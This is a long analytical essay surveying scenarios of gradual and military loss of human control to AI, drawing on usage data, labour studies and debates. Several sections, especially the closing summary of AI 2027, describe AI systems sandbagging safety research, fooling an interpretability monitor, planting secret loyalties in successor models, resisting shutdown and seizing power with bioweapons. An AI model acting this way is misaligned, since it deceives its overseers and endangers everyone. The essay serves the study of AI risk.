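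Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument himself. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies operate in several rival blocs. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, and companies stop selling systems that tell unwelcome truths. People adopt ideologies in which AI deserves a growing share of the world's resources. Countries can't agree to stop because neither side will let the other's AI inspect its own AI closely enough to establish trust. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that keep more than 99% of the value for their own purposes. These systems are misaligned, though they don't seek power. Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it unlikely on that scale.

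Duvenaud agreed that truthful advisers might be enough to prevent coordination failures, but pointed out that political leaders regularly choose bad advisers today. He also thought that people's usefulness has protected them from their own governments, since even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. If people were no longer useful, an alignment mistake they would once have survived could kill them.

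After this exchange, the case that most people could lose their influence is strong, but the case that everyone would is weaker. Whether a few hundred people or none were in charge might make little difference to a citizen without savings or a useful vote, but it matters for the definition of loss of control. If a small group can still correct or stop the AI systems, humanity has lost a great deal, but humans still have control and other people could in principle take it back.

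### Is handing over control always a loss?

Davidson also objected that Kulveit and colleagues treat handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. He argued that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. If AI really were aligned, it could make better decisions for people than they make for themselves, and refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake.

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in a 2026 essay that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would prefer to let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes this as an example of "handoverism", the view that humanity should survive but entrust its future to AI. She doubts that anyone could establish that such a system was benevolent, and asks what democracy would mean then and when most of humanity would have agreed to this.

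Whether people lose control seems to depend mainly on whether they can change their minds. A patient who lets a surgeon decide how to operate can still choose another surgeon next year. People who let AI plan a city's transport could likewise keep the ability to replace it. They would then have delegated without losing control, and might even get more of what they want. With a permanent handover, people would pass the point of no return on purpose, and would have to judge correctly the first time whether the AI was aligned.

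This argument reached the heads of the AI companies in November 2026. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already attacked what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force of society, whether or not that is good. He did so in an October lecture at Harvard, which he adapted as Ball (2026), *The Silent Consensus*. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said in the lecture that believers five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more joblessness and disempowerment than it has. That is fair evidence against a fast version of the process, but weaker evidence against a slow one, in which wages could rise for years before they fell. Ball acknowledged that he might have to reconsider if autonomous AI companies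 began to beat human competitors.

On 25 November, Axios reported a common view among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). The article also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

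Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reported in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei distinguished AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wrote that AI should stay subject to democratic processes and that companies may need to slow or stop some uses, including AI that builds its own successors without enough human supervision. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (2026). Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’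 free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks.

Observers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial that he supported a handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that it was reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thought the denial matched Amodei's earlier public statements, but complained that AI companies reject a handover without having a better plan. The only acceptable alternative Mowshowitz knew of was not to build superintelligent AI.

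In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people hand over tasks one at a time, usually for good reasons, until the government depends on systems that its officials can't follow. On this account, Amodei's distinction doesn't settle the matter, because people lose control without handing over the government itself. Every executive in the quarrel sells products that take over such tasks. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, as writing that it's easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations end up giving more of themselves to AI whatever their original goal was.

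## Which civilian sectors are handed to AI first?

In the gradual accounts, people hand tasks to AI one at a time until they can no longer manage without it. The accounts differ on which tasks people hand over first, and at least their early steps can be checked against data on AI use up to late 2026.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) starts with programming and AI research. The leading company in the scenario concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, because it wants to stay ahead of rivals in China and at home. Code is also easy to train on, since a computer can run a program and check the result at once. Other office workers automate the routine parts of their jobs. Shoppers who once confirmed every purchase get used to letting an AI agent make small ones by itself.

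In Critch's story, AI first takes over the work of managers. Christiano's 2021 story starts with factories, warehouses and investment. Kulveit and colleagues don't set a firm order. They note that people already leave some choices about product recommendations, trading and logistics to algorithms, and they expect AI to make more decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers.

| Scenario | Handed over early | Handed over later | Main reasons |
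|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2019 | Work with results that are quick to measure | Policing, bureaucracy, armies | Cheap feedback |
| Christiano, 2021 | Factories, warehouses, construction, investment, AI design | Drone battles, sensors, audits | High returns, rivalry with China |
| Critch, 2021 | Management | Engineering, then nearly all other work | Competition between firms |
| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Recommendations, trading, logistics | Investment, hiring, culture, government | Competition, cheap copying, light regulation |
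| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | Programming, AI research | Routine office work, then robot factories | Cheap feedback, rival companies and states |

### Programming went first

Anthropic publishes detailed statistics on how people use its model Claude. The data cover one company's customers, many of them programmers, so they are better for comparing kinds of work than for measuring the whole economy.

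For a study of AI agents in early 2026, Anthropic counted tool calls, which are actions an agent takes, such as running a program or searching a database. Software engineering accounted for 49.7% of them, according to the software company Cosmic. Back-office work came next with 9.1%, followed by marketing, sales and finance with about 4% each.

Ability alone doesn't explain this gap. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* cites an estimate that language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs and 90% in office and administrative jobs. The reason given in AI 2027 seems more plausible. Faulty code often fails a test within minutes, while a faulty invoice may go unnoticed until a supplier complains.

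Management hasn't been the first work handed to AI. Managers made up 23% of the roughly 9,700 Claude users surveyed for Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic infers that managers mostly use Claude for other things, and many respondents named judgment and management as abilities that AI lacks. This fits the version of Critch's story in which software replaces engineers before managers. It doesn't refute the ending of the main version, because Critch argued that the order makes little difference.

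These data give even less support to Christiano's scenario, in which factories and building sites are automated early. Few of Claude's users work in transport, construction or food preparation. But a chatbot's records wouldn't include warehouse robots, so the scarcity of these users is only weak evidence about the automation of physical work.

### Help with a task or authority to act?

Many adoption figures don't separate delegation from help with drafting or advice, and the word "automated" can add to the confusion.

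In its Economic Index, Anthropic calls a conversation automated if the user hands over a task with little further input. A request to translate a document counts, even if the user then checks every line. The category therefore measures how much of a task people hand over at once, not whether AI may act without approval.

In September 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of business use through its programming interface, which lets a company's own software call Claude directly, was automated in this sense, compared with about 50% in its chat app. By February 2026 the automated share on the interface had dropped sharply. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* attributes this to a change in how workflows are classified, so the drop isn't good evidence that businesses were taking work back. PPC Land also reports that people were largely absent from individual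 exchanges in automated trading, but its examples are monitoring positions, proposing investments and informing traders, which are closer to giving advice than to having authority over trades.

The June 2026 report also rates Claude's freedom to decide on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, an agent built for programming, than in chat and in Cowork, an agent product for other work. About two-thirds of that difference arose because people delegated more to Claude Code on the same kinds of task. For example, producing a blog post took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but one human prompt in Claude Code. The rating measures freedom within a task, so the user may still read the post before publishing it.

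Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, run by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the important decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work.

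Experts in a subject delegated more than novices, with each prompt leading to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with about five for a novice. Heavy delegation therefore doesn't have to mean that users don't understand the work, at least while they are people who learned the subject themselves. The share of sessions spent on writing and data analysis also roughly doubled over the seven months, to about 20%, so delegation was spreading beyond code. The figures probably understate delegation because they leave out sessions that run without a person at the keyboard, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

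The agent study comes closest to measuring authority to act. Cosmic reports that about 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person in the loop. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, though that would still be 8,000 in every million.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. Anthropic found that users gradually allowed more independence as they got used to the tool, and concluded that they still gave models less freedom than the models could handle, according to The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Similarly, shoppers in AI 2027 stop checking small purchases once they trust the agent.

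Usage records are least informative about government, where dependence on AI might matter most. For example, a benefits office that uses AI only to draft refusals could send the model almost the same requests as an office that lets AI decide which claims to refuse.

### What happened when programmers delegated

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they enter the product, rose from 21.2 per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

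The order had little direct effect. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. A more cautious estimate, which compares each developer's change with that of colleagues in the same month, puts the increase due to AI at about 46%. The company gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools and encouraged them to experiment, so other firms would probably gain less.

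Each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check and couldn't keep up, and the company coped mostly by letting AI do the checking. The share of changes that a human colleague reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviews also became less detailed, with the share of changes that had a written human comment falling from about 39% to about 21%. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored.

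These figures measure authority better than most usage records do, because they show how often a second person had a chance to object. Nearly a third of changes had no human reviewer, though each went in under a developer's name. The share that developers later reversed didn't rise, which suggests quality didn't suddenly collapse. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and is a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain.

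In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of code changes developers saved by 180%. But it raised the number of projects they worked on by only 50%, and the number of finished versions they released for users to install by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but their total use in the first three months didn't.

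Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily either can replace the other. If it is zero, extra code is useless without extra human work. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low.

As an illustration, suppose that code (*C*) and human review (*R*) matter equally at one stage and both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, output (*Y*) is:

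*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*R*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If reviewers keep working at their old pace, doubling the amount of code with AI raises output by about 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only about 26%.

The two studies seem to conflict. In the GitHub data, human work limits what AI can achieve, but at the company, the number of changes per developer doubled while people reviewed a smaller share of them. Part of the difference comes from what the studies measure. He and colleagues didn't measure releases or the value of the added code, so the company may have sped up one stage and hit a limit at the next. But the elasticity also reflects how much human checking firms currently want. If they decide they need less, human work will limit AI less. The bottleneck is therefore some reassurance that people are still involved, but it also gives firms a reason to remove them.

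The handover to AI has already begun in software development. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) quotes the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review of code. OWASP, a security organisation, and Debian, which makes a free operating system, require human review of every change, citing security and the need for someone to take responsibility. Newman and colleagues also surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. Of those asked, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted to higher-level questions such as design and intent. Developers who used AI for reviewing didn't find it easier to keep up with the volume.

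Anthropic is an extreme case. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. But the agents still depended on people. In 80% of session delays, they were waiting for human input, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published in Fortune.

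### Are young workers losing out?

Employment data can show whether employers need fewer people, which matters because Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose political influence as they lose their usefulness. The data don't measure how much AI assists people or how much authority it has.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread loss of jobs in American payroll records up to June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, while employment in less exposed occupations had grown by about 10%. Young people's employment in exposed work was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed work, compared with 15% a year earlier. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more,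 and the declines were mostly in occupations where AI tends to do tasks outright.

In January, Iscenko and Millet (2026) responded to an earlier version of the study by arguing that AI wasn't the most plausible explanation for the gap. The new data weaken one rival explanation, higher interest rates, because the gap kept widening well after rates peaked. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Some of the trends also began before generative AI was widely used. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

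In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, written for the Banque de France, that permanent hiring of young people has also fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Yet fewer contracts ended too, and total employment didn't differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) puts the fall in junior hiring for office jobs at 28% and links it to remote work, since the more of a job someone can do from home, the easier it is to automate. This fits the idea that work without a physical component is handed to AI early.

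The American and French results are compatible, because a firm can hire fewer graduates and keep more of its older staff without changing its total headcount. In both countries, employment among young people has weakened in occupations exposed to AI, but how much AI contributed is still uncertain.

### Could people still take the work back?

The gradual accounts depend on a point of no return as well as heavy use of AI. Before that point, enough people still know how to do the work without AI, their equipment still lets them, and society can get by at their slower pace.

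Software is the sector closest to that point but doesn't seem to have reached it. If the company that He and colleagues studied switched off its AI tools, its output might fall back to about its level in early 2025. That would hurt, but the company was in business then, and 246 of its developers were active throughout the study. Code that no colleague had read would be a harder problem, because developers would have to learn it before they could safely repair it. The number of changes a month roughly tripled while the share without human review rose from 11% to 32%, so about nine times as many unreviewed changes now go in each month.

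Anthropic would find it harder to go back to having people write its code, because a company that gave up its agents would quickly fall behind other AI companies. But if all of them stopped together, the people who used to write the code could start again. Similarly, people can't match the speed of trading algorithms, but exchanges could slow the market down enough for people to trade in it.

In the other sectors with usage data, people hand over much less of their work to AI. Experienced American workers in occupations exposed to AI, who would have to take the work back, show no employment gap like the one among young workers.

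That reassurance may not last, because future experienced workers have to start as beginners. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 50% of developers asked agreed that code review had become less valuable for learning new approaches, and 28% disagreed. If employers hire fewer 22-year-olds and those they hire learn less from checking each other's work, the shortage of experienced people will appear only as the present generation retires, and employment figures for experienced workers could look healthy until then.

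## How do AI systems come to hold armed force in the gradual accounts?

Most of the work people have handed to AI so far does not enable it to compel anyone by force. The gradual accounts therefore have to explain how AI comes to command police officers and soldiers, or the machines that replace them. Christiano's 2019 post offers little more explanation than an image of military leaders giving an order that is ignored.

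In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman objected that the wording misled readers into thinking no robot armies seize the world in these stories. He argued that by that point in the stories, any army worth having would be robotic, so people couldn't win a conflict with AI even if they were united. As evidence of the confusion, he cited a Vox article that described the first part of the post as a story of human irrelevance rather than extinction, and took "influence" to mean skill at persuading people.

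Christiano agreed that Vox had misread him, because he counted control of the military as a central example of influence. But he was reluctant to emphasise robot armies. He expected failure soon after it became possible, and thought there were easier ways to fail than losing a clean war against machines. He also worried that readers who pictured such a war might think unity and stability would solve the problem, when they would only buy time. Shulman replied that AI ends up controlling the means of coercive force either way, and that readers need to know this to understand the outcome. Christiano accepted that he had described the end state badly, but still defended the image of the ignored order.

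They differed more over the first part of the post, where the only fault is in the goals that people set. Christiano didn't think robot armies were a short-term concern in that scenario, because developers could probably train a system to do only things that people would find acceptable on video, which rules out killing them. The videos still look fine when society goes off course. He had written about that moment because people could still have done something then, and it would be far too late once robots were killing everyone.

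Shulman pointed out that Christiano had written about AI tampering with the camera. Christiano answered that most ways of tampering pass through stages that a weaker AI could recognise and penalise, so this protection would probably last until quite late. The protection eventually fails in Christiano's 2021 story.

Christiano also guessed that the robot takeover, which transfers coercive power to AI, would follow within about a year of the point of no return, because AI would be advancing so fast by then. An onlooker might hardly notice the gap between the two events.

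### Soldiers who can't refuse

Rulers have always needed other people to use force for them. In August 1991, for example, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted a special forces unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but its officers refused, and the coup soon collapsed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state with automated police, intelligence services and armed forces would no longer need people to agree to use force for it.

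Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, explains how AI systems could come to hold armed force inside a chain of command. An order to take an island, for example, passes down through several levels, each of which breaks it into smaller orders, until someone steers a ship to a particular spot. The people at each level mostly obey, but they can question or delay an order, and they can refuse one that is plainly unlawful. That makes it harder for one corrupt commander to misuse the whole force.

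Automation removes these people from the bottom up. In a model that the US Air Force is developing, the crew of one aircraft directs several autonomous drones, which replace human wingmen who might have hesitated. The next step is a lead drone that receives a general order, such as suppressing the air defences in an area, and divides the work among a swarm. Armies could in principle repeat this at higher levels until one person commands a force made entirely of machines. A hacker, coup plotter or misaligned AI system that gained control at the top would then control everything below.

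The danger grows well before that extreme. If a thousand officers each command an equal share of a force, someone who wants half of it has to win over 500 of them. If ten AI systems do the same job, control of five is enough, and if all ten run on the same model, a single flaw might compromise the whole force.

Generals might accept this risk because not adopting AI looks worse. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will conclude that AI is faster and possibly cheaper than human operators, and that failing to adopt it may look irresponsible. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected promises to keep a human in the loop to be broken, as earlier assurances that nobody would connect AI to the internet had been.

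Chin and colleagues are less sure that the pressure is always real. Companies that sell military AI may exaggerate the threat from a rival, and talk of an AI race may be partly rhetoric. A government could then give AI a role in its decisions about war to counter a threat that its suppliers had exaggerated.

Decisions about military AI could be politically difficult to reverse too. In a story from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes ways that AI could lead to everyone's death, drones replace soldiers and then most commanders. Political leaders show toughness during negotiations by programming stricter red lines into the drones. They later want to relax those rules, but doing so is technically hard and makes them look weak to voters.

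Torges proposes safeguards modelled on those for nuclear weapons. Armies could authenticate orders with cryptographic codes and limit how much of the force any one system can reach. They could also require a second person's approval for major orders, or build machines that refuse illegal ones. He expects commanders to resist measures of this last kind because they restrict commanders, while the others protect their control. This is moderately reassuring about hackers and misaligned AI, since armies have their own reasons to guard against both. It is less reassuring about coups, because commanders have the least reason to want machines that would refuse illegal orders as a soldier might.

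### Machines loyal to a few people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought, considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. It describes three ways a small group could use such AI to seize power, even in an established democracy.

- **Open loyalty.** In one of the report's examples, officials buy robot soldiers in a hurry because of tension with a rival country. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. Some of the robots' obedience is therefore illegal, and could help the head of state stage a coup.
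- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company replaces the staff with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the boss. That generation passes the loyalty on to its successors, some of which eventually run military equipment.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep the most capable AI for themselves. They use it to design new weapons, hack the army's robots or plan a more traditional coup.

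The plotters wouldn't need to command the whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening.

A successful coup of this kind would be catastrophic for almost everyone, but it would be the concentration of power Davidson predicted in his critique of gradual disempowerment, rather than humanity as a whole losing control.

However, Forethought notes that a misaligned system could hide its aims from the rulers, help them carry out the coup, and then take power for itself. The coup would make this easier, because a dictator who had replaced soldiers, officials and even close allies with AI would have nobody left to turn to when the AI stopped obeying.

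Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Those rules should also make it harder for one misaligned system to seize a decisive share of military force. They would help less if every supplier's system had the same flaw.

### Armies that depend on an AI company

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, is also concerned about shared flaws. In *Could a company overpower nations* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she starts from the idea that people increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already need it to find security holes before attackers do. Eventually every country's military would depend completely on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries.

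Developers are likely to train the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries in broadly similar ways. If the systems on both sides were severely misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments, even without sharing a goal. AI 2027 describes such a deal.

Dependence would be dangerous even if the AI were aligned with its maker. The leading companies are now within a few months of one another, so a customer can switch between them fairly easily. But if AI sped up research so much that a month brought as much progress as a year does today, a company three months behind would be three years behind by today's standard. Governments might then find no other AI good enough to check the leader's.

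The army and police would then rely on a single company. Cotra writes that if the company had trained its AI to obey its chief executive, the government would in effect be staffed by foreign double agents. The company could also refuse to sell its best AI and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

States still have a lot of power over these companies. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026, Anthropic's chief executive raised concerns about how the military would use AI. According to The Nation (2026), the episode showed how determined the Trump administration was to use AI for strategic advantage. A government can win such a dispute or switch suppliers, as long as another supplier exists.

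Cotra suggests requiring companies to offer outsiders any model they use internally. She also wants companies to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls that stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. An independent party would have to check both. Keeping several companies level with one another would also help, but a closer race leaves less time for safety work.

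In a later post about the Hugging Face incident, Cotra connected this dependence to a takeover that starts inside an AI company. A group of rogue agents gradually gains control of the company's operations and of the AI it develops next. Governments and armies may by then rely fully on those systems, which would let the agents seize what she calls hard power without having to defeat an army.

### Is hard power too hard to seize?

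Jake Steckler, who once commanded a US Army company equipped with attack helicopters and drones, thinks such stories leave out most of the difficulty. His *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) responds to Cotra, Shulman and others, and to the LessWrong post "Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over", which he cites as a summary of the field. He argues that a takeover would require an AI that aims to seize power and is physically able to defeat or deter armies, and people careless enough to let it. He sees three ways it might try, alone or in combination.

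In the most common version, AI takes over the military's existing drones and other automated systems and turns them against it. Steckler objects that the US military has over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and that people operate its aircraft, ships and tanks, most of which aren't connected to the internet. His own company had about $400 million worth of equipment, and he says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had fully controlled the internet and the power grid. Most of today's drones have human pilots and use narrow AI, and people still have to switch them on or load them onto catapults.

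The army would therefore have to replace much of this equipment before AI could take it over, and Steckler doubts it would do so quickly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns made them obsolete. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. In a longer paper, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), he identifies eight bottlenecks that slow the adoption of AI, using autonomous drones as his case study.

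This is a strong objection to accounts of a takeover in the next few years, including the one Christiano warned of in November 2026, but a weaker objection to the slower accounts, in which armies have decades to change. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, told Luisa Rodriguez in a 2025 interview that war will eventually become too fast for human thought and push people out of the loop, but that this will take decades. He and Steckler could both be right. A war might shorten the delay. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that even smaller wars make armies more likely to deploy poorly controlled AI or give it dangerous powers, though it calls this the most speculative of its three hypotheses.

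AI can also influence where a helicopter goes when the helicopter has no internet connection. If AI picks the targets and drafts the orders, the crew may carry out its plan by hand. National Defense University's *Losing the Loop* describes how people question a system less as it proves fast and reliable, until its reasoning may count for more than their own. A September 2026 article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, argues that the American military has unrealistic assumptions about how people will make decisions at machine speed. Under pressure to keep up, people may start approving decisions in bundles. Crews would still be a useful safeguard against an order to bomb their own capital, but a much weaker one against a plausible order based on false intelligence.

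AI could build a new arsenal by constructing its own factories, taking over automated ones or persuading people to manufacture weapons for it. Steckler argues that the physical obstacles would take substantial time to overcome, and that the world would become more alert to the risks in the meantime. Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, partly agrees. In another interview with Rodriguez, he said that once AI matches people in general ability, physical infrastructure will be the main limit on its influence, but he expects a rapid transformation of the economy to remove that limit.

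In Critch's production web, companies openly build automated factories years before anyone sees them as a threat. Such factories could later make weapons. Steckler's argument about delay therefore depends on people recognising the danger while the factories are still making ordinary products.

**Persuading armies not to fight.** AI could threaten or deceive leaders into ordering their forces to stand down, or gain control of something so dangerous, such as the nuclear arsenal, that nobody dares to resist. The first version works only if the troops obey. It requires the least hardware of the three, and military discipline helps the AI, because soldiers who would never take orders from a machine might obey a genuine order from a president it had misled.

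Steckler grants that AI might overcome any one obstacle. His main argument is that a takeover requires so many unlikely events that the combination is improbable. Suppose one route has five independent steps, each with an even chance of happening. The chance of all five is about 3%. With three such routes, also independent of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9%.

But the steps probably aren't independent. A country that lets AI command its drones because it fears a rival is also likely to automate its weapons factories and rely on AI for intelligence. If the first step still has a 50% chance but makes each later one 80% likely, a single route succeeds about 20% of the time. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much lower. Still, the disagreement seems to be more about whether the same pressure would remove many obstacles at once than about how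 many obstacles there are.

In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity through their numbers and resources without being superintelligent. His argument leaves open how long they would take to acquire the weapons.

Steckler also worries that takeover stories could put off the officials who need to act. He would rather focus on poorly controlled AI in today's armed forces, partly because many of the remedies would also reduce the more extreme risks. This is good advice even for someone who thinks a takeover is more likely than he does. For instance, a limit on how many drones one system can command protects against hackers and software errors as well as against a takeover.

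### Can control be lost without a military step?

Some writers think people lose control long before machines attack them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the researcher David Dalrymple, who put an irrecoverable loss of control, through economic competition or psychological manipulation, 1 to 5 years away and human extinction 10 to 20 years away. In *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, AI shows people false information on their screens, much as the Stuxnet computer worm deceived technicians at an Iranian nuclear plant. People have already lost power by the time a virus or drones begin to kill them.

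An army under human command could still intervene after civilian industries come to depend on AI. Suppose the haulage firms in the earlier example depend entirely on AI, but soldiers with ordinary rifles still take orders from people. The soldiers could occupy the warehouses and cut the power to the data centres, though they couldn't feed the city afterwards. If the result would be two years of rationing, people could regain control by accepting it, so they haven't passed the point of no return. They have passed that point if nearly everyone would starve before anyone could rebuild the old supply system.

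Short of that extreme, the loss of control is permanent only if something stops people who are willing to accept the consequences of reversing it. In most of the gradual accounts, force stops them, though it doesn't have to come from an army. In Critch's account, companies defend their own facilities, and in Christiano's 2021 story, machines kill the people who try to intervene. A civilian pathway can therefore lead to permanent loss of control without a military step, though it usually requires coercion.

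Slow military automation would help people on this pathway because they would still have a force that obeyed them, but they would have to use it before the consequences of doing so became unbearable.

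## At what point is control lost in AI 2027?

Kokotajlo and colleagues date the last realistic chance of human control in AI 2027 to December 2027, before armies automate in 2028. That automation happens within about a year, far faster than Steckler thinks possible. Their scenario follows one plot until October 2027 and then splits into two endings. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation, then added a more hopeful "slowdown" ending that starts from roughly the same situation.

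### From the company to the government

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, leads the world in AI. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of its newest model, Agent-4. Each copy is better at AI research than any human, and together they improve AI algorithms about 50 times as fast as people could without AI.

Agent-4 is misaligned because OpenBrain's training rewarded it for succeeding at difficult tasks and for appearing honest. Outside a few areas, the training could not reward actual honesty because nobody could check for it. As a result, Agent-4 treats OpenBrain's written rules much as an impatient chief executive treats regulations. When OpenBrain has it design the next model, Agent-5, it plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4.

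An older model that monitors Agent-4 detects that copies of Agent-4 do better at some safety research when random noise is added to them, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to do that work badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also pick up thoughts about deception and AI takeover during unrelated tasks. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 until they know more, but the evidence is circumstantial, and China's leading AI company, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

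In October, a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times. The White House is worried about misalignment and how powerful OpenBrain has become, so it sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick retraining removes the warning signs but leaves Agent-4 as misaligned as before.

Kokotajlo and colleagues judge that people probably have no realistic chance of deciding their own future after December. Agent-4 finishes Agent-5 in November. To win the committee's trust, Agent-5 builds a tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which gives the right answer in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. The committee gives it more autonomy. By December, cabinet members, powerful members of Congress and military leaders can consult it directly, and almost all do so for hours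 every day. Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup already, but it prefers to gain influence quietly because people could probably still "pull the plug".

The military handover follows in 2028. Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI systems make the same argument in Beijing. The commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans production and the usual regulations don't apply. By the end of the year, the zones are producing a million robots a month.

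In 2029 the two countries agree to end the arms buildup and replace their AI systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The public believes it will serve both nations, but it serves the two misaligned systems that designed it. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They spread without symptoms until a chemical spray triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

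### Was December 2027 the point of no return?

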